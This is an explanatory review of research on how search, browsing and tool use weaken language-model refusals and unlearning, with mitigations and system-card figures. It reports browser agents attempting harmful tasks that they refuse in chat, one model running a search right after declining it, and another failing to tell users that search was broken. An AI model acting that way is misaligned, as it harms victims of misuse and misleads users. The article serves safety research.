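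A developer could combine data filtering with refusal training, but it may be harder to teach a model when to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions normally. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

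The researchers suggest that the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to notice that a subject was unfamiliar. This fits measurements of its activations, which separated medicine from other subjects almost as well as an unfiltered model's did, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore refuse a whole field reliably but struggle to refuse only its dangerous part. With retrieval, it could treat a page of vaccination advice much like one about making a pathogen more dangerous.

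Filtering also does little about requests that don't depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups whose models were sometimes easier to attack after toxic or generally harmful text was filtered out. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not general tendencies such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. A filtered model could probably still write the misleading climate speech, for example. Filtering helps most with requests that depend on a specific fact, but a retrieved page can supply that fact.

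The same concern applies to specialised software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may increasingly be able to help users restore capabilities that developers filtered out of biological tools.

### Unlearned models with search tools

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, studied unlearning in models that could look things up. They made Qwen3-4B forget facts about famous people, using four methods:

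- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that correct answers become less likely.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer other answers to the correct ones.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) only penalises the correct answers.
- Rejection tuning trains the model to decline.

They then asked about those people with and without tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer, so a lower score means better forgetting. The averages that the paper emphasises include adversarially worded questions, which the table leaves out.

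| Model | Fill in the blank: no tools | Fill in the blank: tools | Direct question: no tools | Direct question: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.7 | 37.4 | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| DPO | 31.5 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 45.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
| NPO | 26.5 | 48.2 | 27.5 | 78.3 |

Tools restored unlearned knowledge most clearly after NPO, which halved the model's score on direct questions. With tools, the NPO model did almost as well as the original model with tools. Chen, Liu and colleagues also report that unlearning generally made models use tools more often on the unlearned subjects. This makes sense, since a model that can't answer a question from memory more often needs to look it up.

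The other methods fit the paper's title less neatly. DPO never made the model forget the answers to direct questions. After gradient ascent, tools raised the score on direct questions by less than two points, compared with almost 25 for the original model. Rejection tuning, a kind of refusal training, also held up fairly well on direct questions. It had no effect on fill-in-the-blank items even without tools, so the model seems to have learned to decline only one form of question.

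Tools also raise the scores of models that haven't unlearned anything, so not all of an unlearned model's gain is recovered knowledge. On fill-in-the-blank items, gradient ascent lowered the score by 25 points both with and without tools, so the effect of unlearning survived in full even though the score with tools was 17 points higher. The score with tools indicates what the deployed system will reveal, but finding out whether tools undo unlearning requires comparing the unlearned model with the original when both have the same tools.

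*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the methods differ. The researchers made two models forget facts about invented authors, then tested them with a passage containing the answer. Gradient ascent left Gemma-2B almost unable to use the passage, while NPO did much less damage. RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity on the material, often made it produce repeated nonsense. So retrieval may restore knowledge only if unlearning has left the model able to use text about the subject.

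Peng and colleagues treat this loss as a defect. They have in mind harmless but protected material, such as a book chapter or a user's own records, which a model should not recall but should be able to use when the user supplies it. They add a third term to the usual unlearning objective, which training tries to minimise:

J = −λ<sub>f</sub>L<sub>f</sub> + λ<sub>r</sub>L<sub>r</sub> + λ<sub>c</sub>C

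L<sub>f</sub> is the model's error on the material to forget, and the minus sign means training increases it. L<sub>r</sub> is the error on material to keep. C measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when the passage is in the prompt, and each λ weights its term. With this change, RMU's score for using the passage rose from at most 0.05 to at least 0.97 out of 1, while its score for answering from memory stayed at about 0.01.

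This would be the wrong objective for weapons knowledge, because it trains the model to use the information the developer wanted to keep from it. O'Brien and colleagues counted a similar inability to read supplied text as a benefit of circuit breaking. Whether a model should be able to use a removed fact when a page supplies it depends on why the developer removed that fact.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, propose a strict standard, under which an agent has forgotten something only if none of its permitted routes can recover it:

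recoverability = highest average recovery score over all permitted routes

The routes to the material include the model's weights, notes saved from earlier conversations, and tools. The agent must also keep its other abilities, so switching off search doesn't count as success.

Their experiment doesn't settle whether current methods meet this standard. They tested two models with three unlearning methods each, again on invented authors. Search lowered the average score on forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on authors the models should have remembered, from 34.9 to 17.3. Qwen3-8B returned nothing for 24% to 58% of questions, so the agents were mostly failing to use search. Saved notes raised the score on forgotten authors in five of the six cases. According to one caption, however, neither the notes nor the search pages contained anything about those authors.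 If that is right, the notes may have shown the models how to word their answers rather than helped them recover forgotten information.

### Copyrighted text

Limits on reciting books from memory are imperfect even without retrieval. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models despite their safeguards. Even a perfect limit on reciting from memory would not determine what a model does with a page it has just fetched.

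Chen, Liu and colleagues also tested knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Unlearning with NPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 37.9 to 9.7. Giving it tools raised the score to 29.8, while the original model with tools scored 43.3. With tools, the unlearned Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9, almost as high as the original's 34.9. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer without tools, but with them it found the exact answer by searching the web and retrieving text from the book.

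These scores are for answering questions about the books, not for reproducing their text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) treats long word-for-word quotations as the risk and tries to preserve facts, which copyright doesn't protect. By that standard, an agent's looking up a character's name is acceptable, even if it undoes the unlearning.

The copyright requests in the AgentREVEAL test come closer to measuring reproduction, but the models already reproduced much of the text from memory, and some of the pages didn't contain the requested work. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do with the full text of a chapter or news article.

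A check on the output could cover both memory and retrieval because it doesn't depend on where the model got the words. In the *Certified Mitigation* approach, software compares the answer with a collection of protected texts and treats any exact match above a set length as risky. But it misses articles that aren't in the collection, such as one published that morning, and close paraphrases, which contain no long match. It could also block a legitimate answer, such as when a user pastes in a chapter they own and asks for its spelling to be corrected.

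A model can identify the source of text it retrieves, but it often has no reliable record of where a memorised passage came from. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who republishes its text to give credit. Search-enabled assistants can do this, although they may credit a page that copied from Wikipedia or invent a source.

Crediting the source doesn't by itself make a long quotation acceptable, particularly from a paywalled article. The argument that the user could read the page anyway is reasonable for a free page, but it fails if the search tool has access the user lacks. A long quotation, or a paraphrase detailed enough to replace the article, then gives the user something they would otherwise have to pay for.

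### Personal data

Retrieval can reduce one kind of personal data leak and create another. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model without refusal training. Its training data included the Enron emails, a public collection of about 500,000 messages from the failed energy company. The researchers gave the model 5,000 prompts meant to elicit contact details, first alone and then with different kinds of added text. The table shows how many details the model revealed.

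| Added text | Training data: emails | Training data: phones | Training data: web addresses | Retrieved text: emails | Retrieved text: phones | Retrieved text: web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | – | – | – |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 252 | 7 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
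| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 65 | 66 |

Retrieval almost stopped the model from revealing email addresses from its training data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the retrieved text instead of its memory. Disruption may explain part of the effect, since adding random characters alone produced about three-quarters of the drop. But random characters had almost no effect when the researchers gave the model the beginnings of 1,000 training passages. The model closely completed 213 passages on its own, 211 with random characters, and between 33 and 70 with retrieval.

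However, the last row shows that the model repeated personal details when the retrieved text contained them. Counting details from both memory and retrieved text, it revealed 82 phone numbers, three times as many as without retrieval, and 87 web addresses, up from 34. Only email addresses were revealed less often overall. In separate attacks on systems built with Llama chat models and GPT-3.5, between 54 and 116 of 250 prompts made the system repeat private documents word for word.

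These models are old, so the figures shouldn't be taken as rates for current products. But the basic problem remains, and *SoK* (2026) reviews a large body of later work on privacy in RAG systems. A model with a patient's record in its prompt usually can't tell whether the person asking has a right to see it, and keeping the record out of the weights doesn't change that.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate text, because models memorise repeated passages more readily, and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. This should make the model less likely to reproduce someone's home address from memory, but an agent can still find the address if it is on a web page.

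An agent can also infer things that no single page contains. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a group of agents collected the public posts of people who used pseudonyms and inferred highly private details about them, accurately and at low cost. A single model asked to write a profile from the same kind of text did much worse, which is another case where dividing a task among agents made it more dangerous. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) also examines the privacy risks of combining people's public traces, using mainstream commercial models. Such experiments test what models can do when set up for profiling, so they don't show how often an ordinary assistant would refuse to profile a neighbour.

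Unlearning doesn't address this kind of profiling either. Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument because unlearning for privacy aims to remove the influence of a person's data from the model, which a developer can do even if the same facts are still online. Chen, Liu and colleagues count a sourced answer as a failure of unlearning only if it reveals something the system is not supposed to disclose at all. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may also want its system to stop revealing those facts, but unlearning can't stop the system from looking them up.

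### Which limits need a separate rule for retrieved text?

The ordinary refusal policy should cover dangerous technical knowledge whether the model remembers it or reads it on a page, because people could do the same things with it either way. A developer who has filtered the training data therefore still needs refusal training that works with documents in the prompt. A company that controls the document collection can also limit who gets access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a model to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, which would let a filtered model help a vaccine laboratory without making that knowledge available in every other conversation. This restriction wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download and connect to the open web.

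Copyrighted text needs a separate rule for retrieval, because a ban on reciting memorised books doesn't help decide how much of a fetched article a model may quote. A sensible rule would allow facts and short, credited quotations, limit long extracts and paraphrases that replace the original, and be stricter about pages the user couldn't open. It would also need an exception for reworking text the user supplied.

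The case for limiting retrieved material is strongest for personal data, because cleaning the training set doesn't address the two main risks, which are retrieval from private document collections and from the open web. For private collections, the rule has to depend on whether the user has permission to see a document, and the retriever should enforce it before any text reaches the model. For the open web, the rule has to cover compiled profiles as well as individual facts. A person's employer, running route and children's school may each be public, but a single page listing all three would help a stalker.

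## What have tests of released products found?

In a search product such as ChatGPT, the company gives the language model a system prompt, blocks some websites and runs filters that can stop an answer partway through. These safeguards may keep the product just as safe even if the model refuses less when it searches. They may also block requests that the model would have answered.

### The same models as chatbots and browser agents

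In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial models still refuse harmful requests when they operate a web browser. They first posted the work in October 2024 as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*. Of their 100 tasks, 47 involved writing and spreading harmful content, and 53 involved harmful actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. The agents worked on imitation websites in 77 of the tasks.

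Each task also has a chat version with the same aim. For example, the chat version might ask for a deceptive email, and the browser version would ask the agent to write it to a particular address. When the researchers made these requests directly, GPT-4o complied with 12% in chat and attempted 74% as a browser agent. Each figure has a sampling error of less than 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

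GPT-4o's result is not typical, though. The table gives the rates for all eight browser agents.

| Model | Version | Harmful tasks attempted as a browser agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 25 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 11 |
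| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 10 |

Refusal rates fell least, compared with chat, for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. All eight agents completed 10 harmless browsing tasks, so the low rates aren't only due to an inability to browse.

The extra details in the browser versions can't explain much of the gap in refusals between chat and browser, even though they might have made the requests look more innocent. When Kumar and colleagues gave the models the browser versions with dummy tools for jobs like sending email, but no browser, the models refused about as reliably as they had in chat.

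This result is surprising because Rodríguez and colleagues found that merely making tools visible weakened refusal in all eight open models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have had more safety training on tool calls. But the dummy tools may also have been unable to carry out some of the tasks, which would partly explain the low rate of harm.

Prompt length doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Gemini became more compliant.

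The remaining explanation is the agent's whole way of working, in which it keeps a long record of pages and past actions and makes a new decision at every step. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training included too few examples of this kind of work. Repeated prompting may also contribute. In their logs, some models refused several times in a row and then acted, which implies that the software kept prompting them for the next step after a refusal. GPT-4o, for instance, apologised and then ran the search it had just declined.

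Repeated asking could matter a great deal. If a model had a 12% chance of complying at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of complying at least once would be:

1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup> ≈ 72%

The close match with 74% is probably a coincidence, because real steps aren't independent and the 12% for GPT-4o is a share of requests, not a chance per step. Still, a product that ends the task at the first refusal could be much safer than one that uses the same model but keeps prompting it after a refusal.

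GPT-4o also judged most of the results. Kumar and colleagues checked its labels by hand and found errors in both directions, but not enough to change their conclusion. They scored whether an agent attempted the harm, not whether it succeeded.

In a second comparison with a similar result, a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). Chiang and colleagues (2025) ran that test. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, they identify three design choices that weaken refusal: putting the user's request in the system prompt, generating actions over many steps, and feeding the model a running record of what it has seen and done. They also warn that mock-up websites, which many such tests use, could give misleading results, a caution that applies to most of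 the tasks Kumar and colleagues used.

Neither result is a failure rate for ChatGPT or any other consumer product. Kumar and colleagues built their agents with OpenHands, an open-source framework, and turned off Gemini's safety filter, at least when testing attacks. They told the model providers and the makers of the agent frameworks about their findings before publishing. In January 2025, the security company Invariant Labs announced in *Enhancing Browser Agent Safety with Guardrails* that it had added safeguards to OpenHands. Repeating the test with those safeguards on could give a lower failure rate even if the models hadn't changed.

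### OpenAI's first research and browsing agents

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests, when they release a major model or product. A card could answer the question directly by comparing a model's refusal rates on the same requests with tools on and off. Parts of OpenAI's cards come close to this comparison, but their main refusal tables compare different models.

Deep research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, searches the web over many steps and writes a cited report. It runs on an early version of o3 trained for browsing. In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the product gave safe answers to 97% of requests for forbidden content, compared with 98% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1. On a harder set of requests, it gave safe answers to 89%, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 93% for o1-mini. It also answered 86% of harmless requests that sound dangerous,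 compared with 79% for o1.

These scores show that a search product can refuse about as well as the chat models of its time, but they don't isolate the effect of browsing on the underlying model, because the models also differed in their training. OpenAI could have measured this effect, since it tested the product's dangerous capabilities both with and without browsing. The card also compares models on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, but all of them had browsing on.

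OpenAI warned that deep research might give information at "a level of detail that our models would not otherwise provide", and reported that an outside tester had used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. In response, it revised some policies, trained the model further to refuse and monitored for abuse. It also lists a blocklist and output filters among its protections against forbidden content.

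OpenAI's privacy protections made deep research more likely to follow the company's rules on personal data. On 55 hand-written requests, it followed them 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version the card calls "rails free". On 200 synthetic requests, the figures were 98% and 78%. The protections included both new training and a blocklist, so the improvement could have come from either.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can also operate websites and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent gave safer answers than o3 in all 11 categories of a difficult test based on real conversations, by about 8 percentage points on average. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite. But o3 is a different model from the same family, and OpenAI had given the agent its own safety training, so the comparison can't show that tools are harmless.

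Some of the card's comparisons do account for browsing. OpenAI gave o3 browsing for the factual accuracy tests, explaining that this was the appropriate comparison for an agent that can always browse. It also tested the agent for gender bias with and without tools, but the refusal tables contain no such comparison.

OpenAI separately tested whether the agent would decline forbidden tasks. The agent refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, while an earlier OpenAI browser agent based on o3 refused 98%. OpenAI allows a chatbot to explain how to transfer money but forbids the agent from making the transfer, so a difference between chat and agent would be intended here.

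### The cards of 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was reporting more about agents, but still mostly in separate tests. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) tests responses to difficult conversations without the product's filters, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour. For example, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely 93.4% of the time to requests for help with violent crime. OpenAI stresses that it chose hard cases and that these error rates don't represent ordinary use.

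To estimate what happens in ordinary use, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. Most of these conversations are harmless, so this rate can't be compared with the percentages from tests that use only harmful requests. The rate also averages over all ChatGPT traffic, so a problem confined to searches could easily go unnoticed.

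OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, adds tests of harmful requests to agents, including chats in which the model can act through connected services. A judge scores the model's actions as well as its final message, so a model that politely refuses but then makes a harmful tool call should fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result doesn't show how either model's performance as an agent compares with its performance in ordinary chat.

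For cybersecurity, the table compares the percentage of safe responses from five models in chat conversations drawn from real use and in two kinds of artificial agent environment.

| Model | Chat | Synthetic agent tasks | Partly synthetic agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.1 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95.7 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
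| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0 | 99.2 | 99.7 |

Every model scored higher as an agent than in chat. The two tests used different requests, and the chat requests may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show that tools make these models refuse better. But the scores suggest that large failures like GPT-4o's in 2024 are no longer typical of OpenAI's models on plain cybersecurity requests, at least in the environments OpenAI tested.

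OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards worked equally well in two products, the coding agent Codex and an always-on assistant called dots. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack simulation in each product. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. Testing one model in two settings is close to the ideal comparison, but this test measured the safeguards around the model, not the model's own refusals. Both products are also agents, so the results can't show a difference between agents and chat.

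SecureBio, an outside group, tested GPT-6 Astra's protections against biological misuse. With safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. SecureBio counted both blocked answers and evasive answers as refusals, so its figures reflect the combined effect of the filters and the model.

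OpenAI's own test of the model without its full safeguards gave a much higher score of 99.8% on severe biological requests. The gap probably arose because SecureBio used different requests and drew the line between acceptable and harmful in a different place, not because adding safeguards made the system less safe. For the same reason, subtracting one published score from another doesn't show how much a product's filters contribute.

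OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists additions since then, including a card for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so even the September figures apply to particular versions of these products.

### Refusals, factual errors and hijacking

Failing to refuse is only one way a product can go wrong while searching. Deep research invented or misstated facts in 13% of cases on a test about people, although OpenAI says this figure overstates the problem because some reference answers were out of date. Its accuracy on the same test was 86%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Search can therefore make a product more accurate even if it makes the model more willing to answer forbidden questions, and a single "safety" score would hide both changes.

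Some factual errors occur because search isn't working. OpenAI reports that when it disabled the search tool in tasks that needed it, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting failed in 77.8% of cases to tell the user that search wasn't working, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Misleading a user about search is a serious fault, but it is unrelated to whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

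Prompt injection is a separate problem from refusing a user's own harmful request. OpenAI's safeguards reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks on deep research from 1.5–4% to at most 0.5% for text pages. In a later test, dots received 50,000 simulated emails, and none of the 16,600 attacks among them succeeded.

Accuracy scores can also make refusals look like ignorance. ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on questions about social stereotypes that had clear answers, but OpenAI found that most of the agent's errors were refusals to answer when it had enough information and was allowed to answer.

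### When the app and the developer interface disagree

People often test a model both in the company's app and through its developer interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. If the same question gets a refusal in one and an answer in the other, it is hard to tell whether the model or the search tool is responsible, because the product's other layers could also cause the difference.

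OpenAI describes its approach as a combination of refusals trained into the model, automatic classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse. Leaving aside the last of these, which acts after the answer has arrived, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the filters miss it:

P(harm reaches the user) = P(model complies) × P(filters miss it | model complies)

Suppose that a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in chat, and the product's filters miss 20% of the harmful answers. With search, the model complies with 30%, but stricter filters miss 5%. Users then receive harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in chat and 1.5% with search. The product is slightly safer with search, even though the model refuses much less often. An outsider who saw only the final answers would wrongly conclude that the model refuses more often with search.

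OpenAI's safeguards differ between its interfaces. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour when it uses tools, but not in Chat Completions, a developer interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In another developer interface, OpenAI can monitor some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation, because nothing links those requests together. OpenAI separately blocks ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

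Refusals can also depend on the user's account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as high risk, and it relaxes some refusals for verified security researchers. In ChatGPT, OpenAI applies stricter rules on sexual content and gore to users it believes are under 18. Two people could therefore get different answers from the same model in the same app, and a tester who has sent hundreds of harmful requests from one account may no longer see what an ordinary user would.

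The answer in a product test may also come from a different model than the one being tested. OpenAI made the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, accepting that this would inconvenience legitimate users. In ChatGPT and Codex, it gives them an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. An answer obtained that way is weak evidence of what the original model would refuse.

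If a model refuses in its own words through the developer interface but answers the same question in the app, the difference is worth investigating as a possible effect of search. The app's filters can't be the cause, because a filter can only remove an answer. Something must have changed what the model wrote, such as the system prompt, the pages it retrieved, the model version or random variation.

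The opposite case, where the app refuses and the developer interface answers, reveals less about the model. A filter may have blocked the answer, the app's system prompt may be stricter, or the company may be treating the account with more caution. The model's own tendency to refuse could be the same in both. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a product for schoolchildren, who see only the final answer, but a company that builds its own search tool on the developer interface may be relying on protections that exist only in the app.

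## What narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

A developer can try to narrow the refusal gap by changing the model's instructions, its training, or how retrieved pages reach it, by filtering its answers, or by changing the software that carries out its tool calls. Most of these methods help somewhat. Their drawbacks are less clear, because researchers have tested them much more thoroughly on harmful requests than on ordinary ones.

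### Safety instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the prompt. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a search query and, if they found any, to change the query or explain why they couldn't continue. They added a second instruction to check the finished answer in a similar way.

With these instructions, agents refused more often in 50 of 60 comparisons. On XSTest, the agents' average refusal rate rose from 80% to 86%, compared with 97% for the same models without retrieval. On SafeArena, it rose from 61% to 73%, compared with 84% without retrieval. The instructions closed about a third of the gap on XSTest and about half on SafeArena.

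The gains were uneven. Llama 3.2's AutoGen agent rose from 61% to 82% on SafeArena, matching the plain model, while Mistral's Agno web agent fell from 57% to 55%. Yu and colleagues conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the loss of safety. That seems too harsh, since the prompts recovered half the loss on SafeArena, although the study's main results don't show whether the agents also began refusing harmless requests.

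Safety instructions also reduce forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira told models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and not to open sensitive personal data without explicit permission. *Behavior Beyond Text* tested a prompt with similar reminders. The table's first six rows give the percentage of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call. The other five give the conditional failure rate from *Behavior Beyond Text*, which covers only requests the model refused in chat.

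| Measure | Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden call | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 |
| Conditional failure rate | Qwen3-14B | 63 | 39 |
| | Mistral-7B | 25 | 23 |
| | Command R 7B | 8 | 4 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 3 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 11 |

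All eleven models improved, but Gemma's failures almost disappeared while Mistral's hardly changed. The two measures aren't comparable, partly because the first includes jailbreaks. The conditional failure rates also need careful reading, because the chat versions of the requests carried the same safety reminders. These reminders may have made a model refuse more requests in chat, so its two rates may cover different sets of requests.

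Instructions can also raise failure rates. When Cartagena and Teixeira told models to call tools proactively, GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls rose from 69% to 84%. DeepSeek's fell from 79% to 50%, mainly because it called tools less often. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, a similar prompt roughly doubled the failure rates of Mistral and Command R but not those of the other three models. Developers can't predict these effects from another model's results, so they have to test the actual prompt on the model they use.

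For legitimate requests, Cartagena and Teixeira checked only whether models made forbidden calls. A model that the safety prompt made too cautious to do the task would have passed, so these tests don't show how much the prompt hinders legitimate use.

### Training

Yang and colleagues, whose search-trained models often wrote harmful queries, added a penalty to the training reward:

r = r<sub>task</sub> − λp, where p = max(0, h · d)

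Here r<sub>task</sub> is the reward for answering the question correctly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vector h is the model's activation at the point where a search query begins, and d is the direction associated with harmful queries, both scaled to length 1. The penalty applies only when h points towards d. A frozen copy of the original model computes h, so training can't lower the penalty just by changing the model's internal representations.

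This training needed only ordinary questions, because about 10% of harmless queries for Qwen and 14% for Llama also fell slightly on the harmful side. Their average projection was around 0.04. With λ at 16, that gives a penalty of 0.64, which is large compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

After 200 training steps, the models' queries were as safe as those of the original models, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computing per step. Adding harmful requests to the training data brought no further benefit. When trained on harmful requests alone, with the penalty but no reward for correct answers, the model either stopped searching or searched for the word "query".

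Yang and colleagues measured this gain only under conditions that made the models search before they could refuse. Returning to the original level may also not be enough, since the original Qwen's queries averaged only 36 out of 100 for safety in a related test under such conditions. As a control, the researchers replaced d with a random direction and saw no benefit. But none of the 30,016 training queries fell on the penalised side of that direction, so the control amounted to training without a penalty and can't show that the choice of d matters.

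Zhan and colleagues reward safe queries as well as penalising unsafe ones. Their method, SafeSearch, mixes ordinary questions with harmful requests during training. For a harmful request, a judge model scores the final answer and each query, and the reward is roughly:

R = F + λ(v<sub>1</sub> + ηv<sub>2</sub> + η<sup>2</sup>v<sub>3</sub> + …)

F is negative for an unsafe answer and ranges from 1 to 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. Each v is positive for a safe query and negative for an unsafe one, λ sets how much the queries count relative to the answer, and η, between 0 and 1, makes later queries count for less. If λ is 1, η is 0.5 and each v is either 1 or −1, an agent that makes two safe queries and gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 gets a reward of 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the second query were unsafe, the reward would be 3.5. A helpful safe answer gets a higher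 reward than a bare refusal, so training encourages the model to remain useful.

SafeSearch reduced harmful answers by more than 90% across three test sets in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions was comparable to that of an agent trained only to be useful. This is the largest improvement reported for a search agent in any of these studies. The reward for the final answer probably accounts for much of the improvement, since blocking unsafe queries alone had barely reduced harmful answers in the same team's earlier test. Zhan and colleagues appear to have used the same judge model for training and evaluation, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

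Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained tool-using models to carry out ordinary requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive ones, such as deleting files. On the team's own set of malicious requests, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 5.6% to 97.3%.

After training, the same model's accuracy on BFCL, a public test of whether models call tools correctly, fell from 95.5% to 68.5%. On a second version, BFCL-Live, it fell from 74.8% to 32.2%. These results contradict the team's claim that general ability did not fall significantly. The model improved on the team's own harmless tasks, from 75.0% to 92.5%, perhaps because they resembled its training more closely. A prompt guard, which the team tested as an alternative to training, reduced the score on those tasks to 4.3%.

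Asking for confirmation is a sensible protection against accidents, but it does nothing against a user who wants the harm, because that user will just say yes. Sha and colleagues counted a request for confirmation as recognising the threat on one public test set, so the score on that set overstates the protection against malicious users.

Developers can also push a model's activations along the refusal direction while it runs, without retraining it. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, a small push reduced Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing its tool use on harmless ones. A push that reduced Command R's unsafe calls from 12% to 4% raised its wrongful refusals from 3% to 18%. In Gemma, a push that achieved the same reduction in unsafe calls eliminated 82% of harmless tool calls. The method takes little compute, but a developer has to tune it for each model.

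### Changing how pages reach the model

In the AgentREVEAL experiments, fetching a page in a turn before the harmful request removed about a quarter of the rise in the average harm score. Nawal and colleagues proposed this order as a remedy, called DEFER, and found that it didn't reduce the models' performance on trivia questions.

DEFER is difficult to apply because the user controls whether the page or the request comes first. In the experiment, the user asked only for the page in one message, then made the harmful request in the next. People normally put a link and a request in the same message, and someone with a harmful aim has no reason to separate them. A company's software could imitate DEFER by fetching any linked page before showing the model the rest of the message, but this wouldn't work for a search agent, which has to read the request to know what to look for.

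Part of DEFER's benefit may also come from placing the request after the page. If so, a developer could get that part of the benefit by repeating the user's request below the fetched text, which would work for search agents too. None of these studies tested this.

Another option is to filter the pages. Nawal and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that most directly enabled the harmful request, and 18.8% of those that argued against it. A better filter would catch more of the enabling pages, but in some models harm also increased with pages that oppose the request, which people wouldn't want to block.

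Shortening the pages didn't solve the problem either. In the main test, full pages raised the average harm score by 0.86 points compared with no page. Summaries still raised it by 0.58 points, and using only the most relevant passages raised it by 0.88. Selecting passages by relevance keeps the text most closely related to the harmful request, which would explain why it didn't help.

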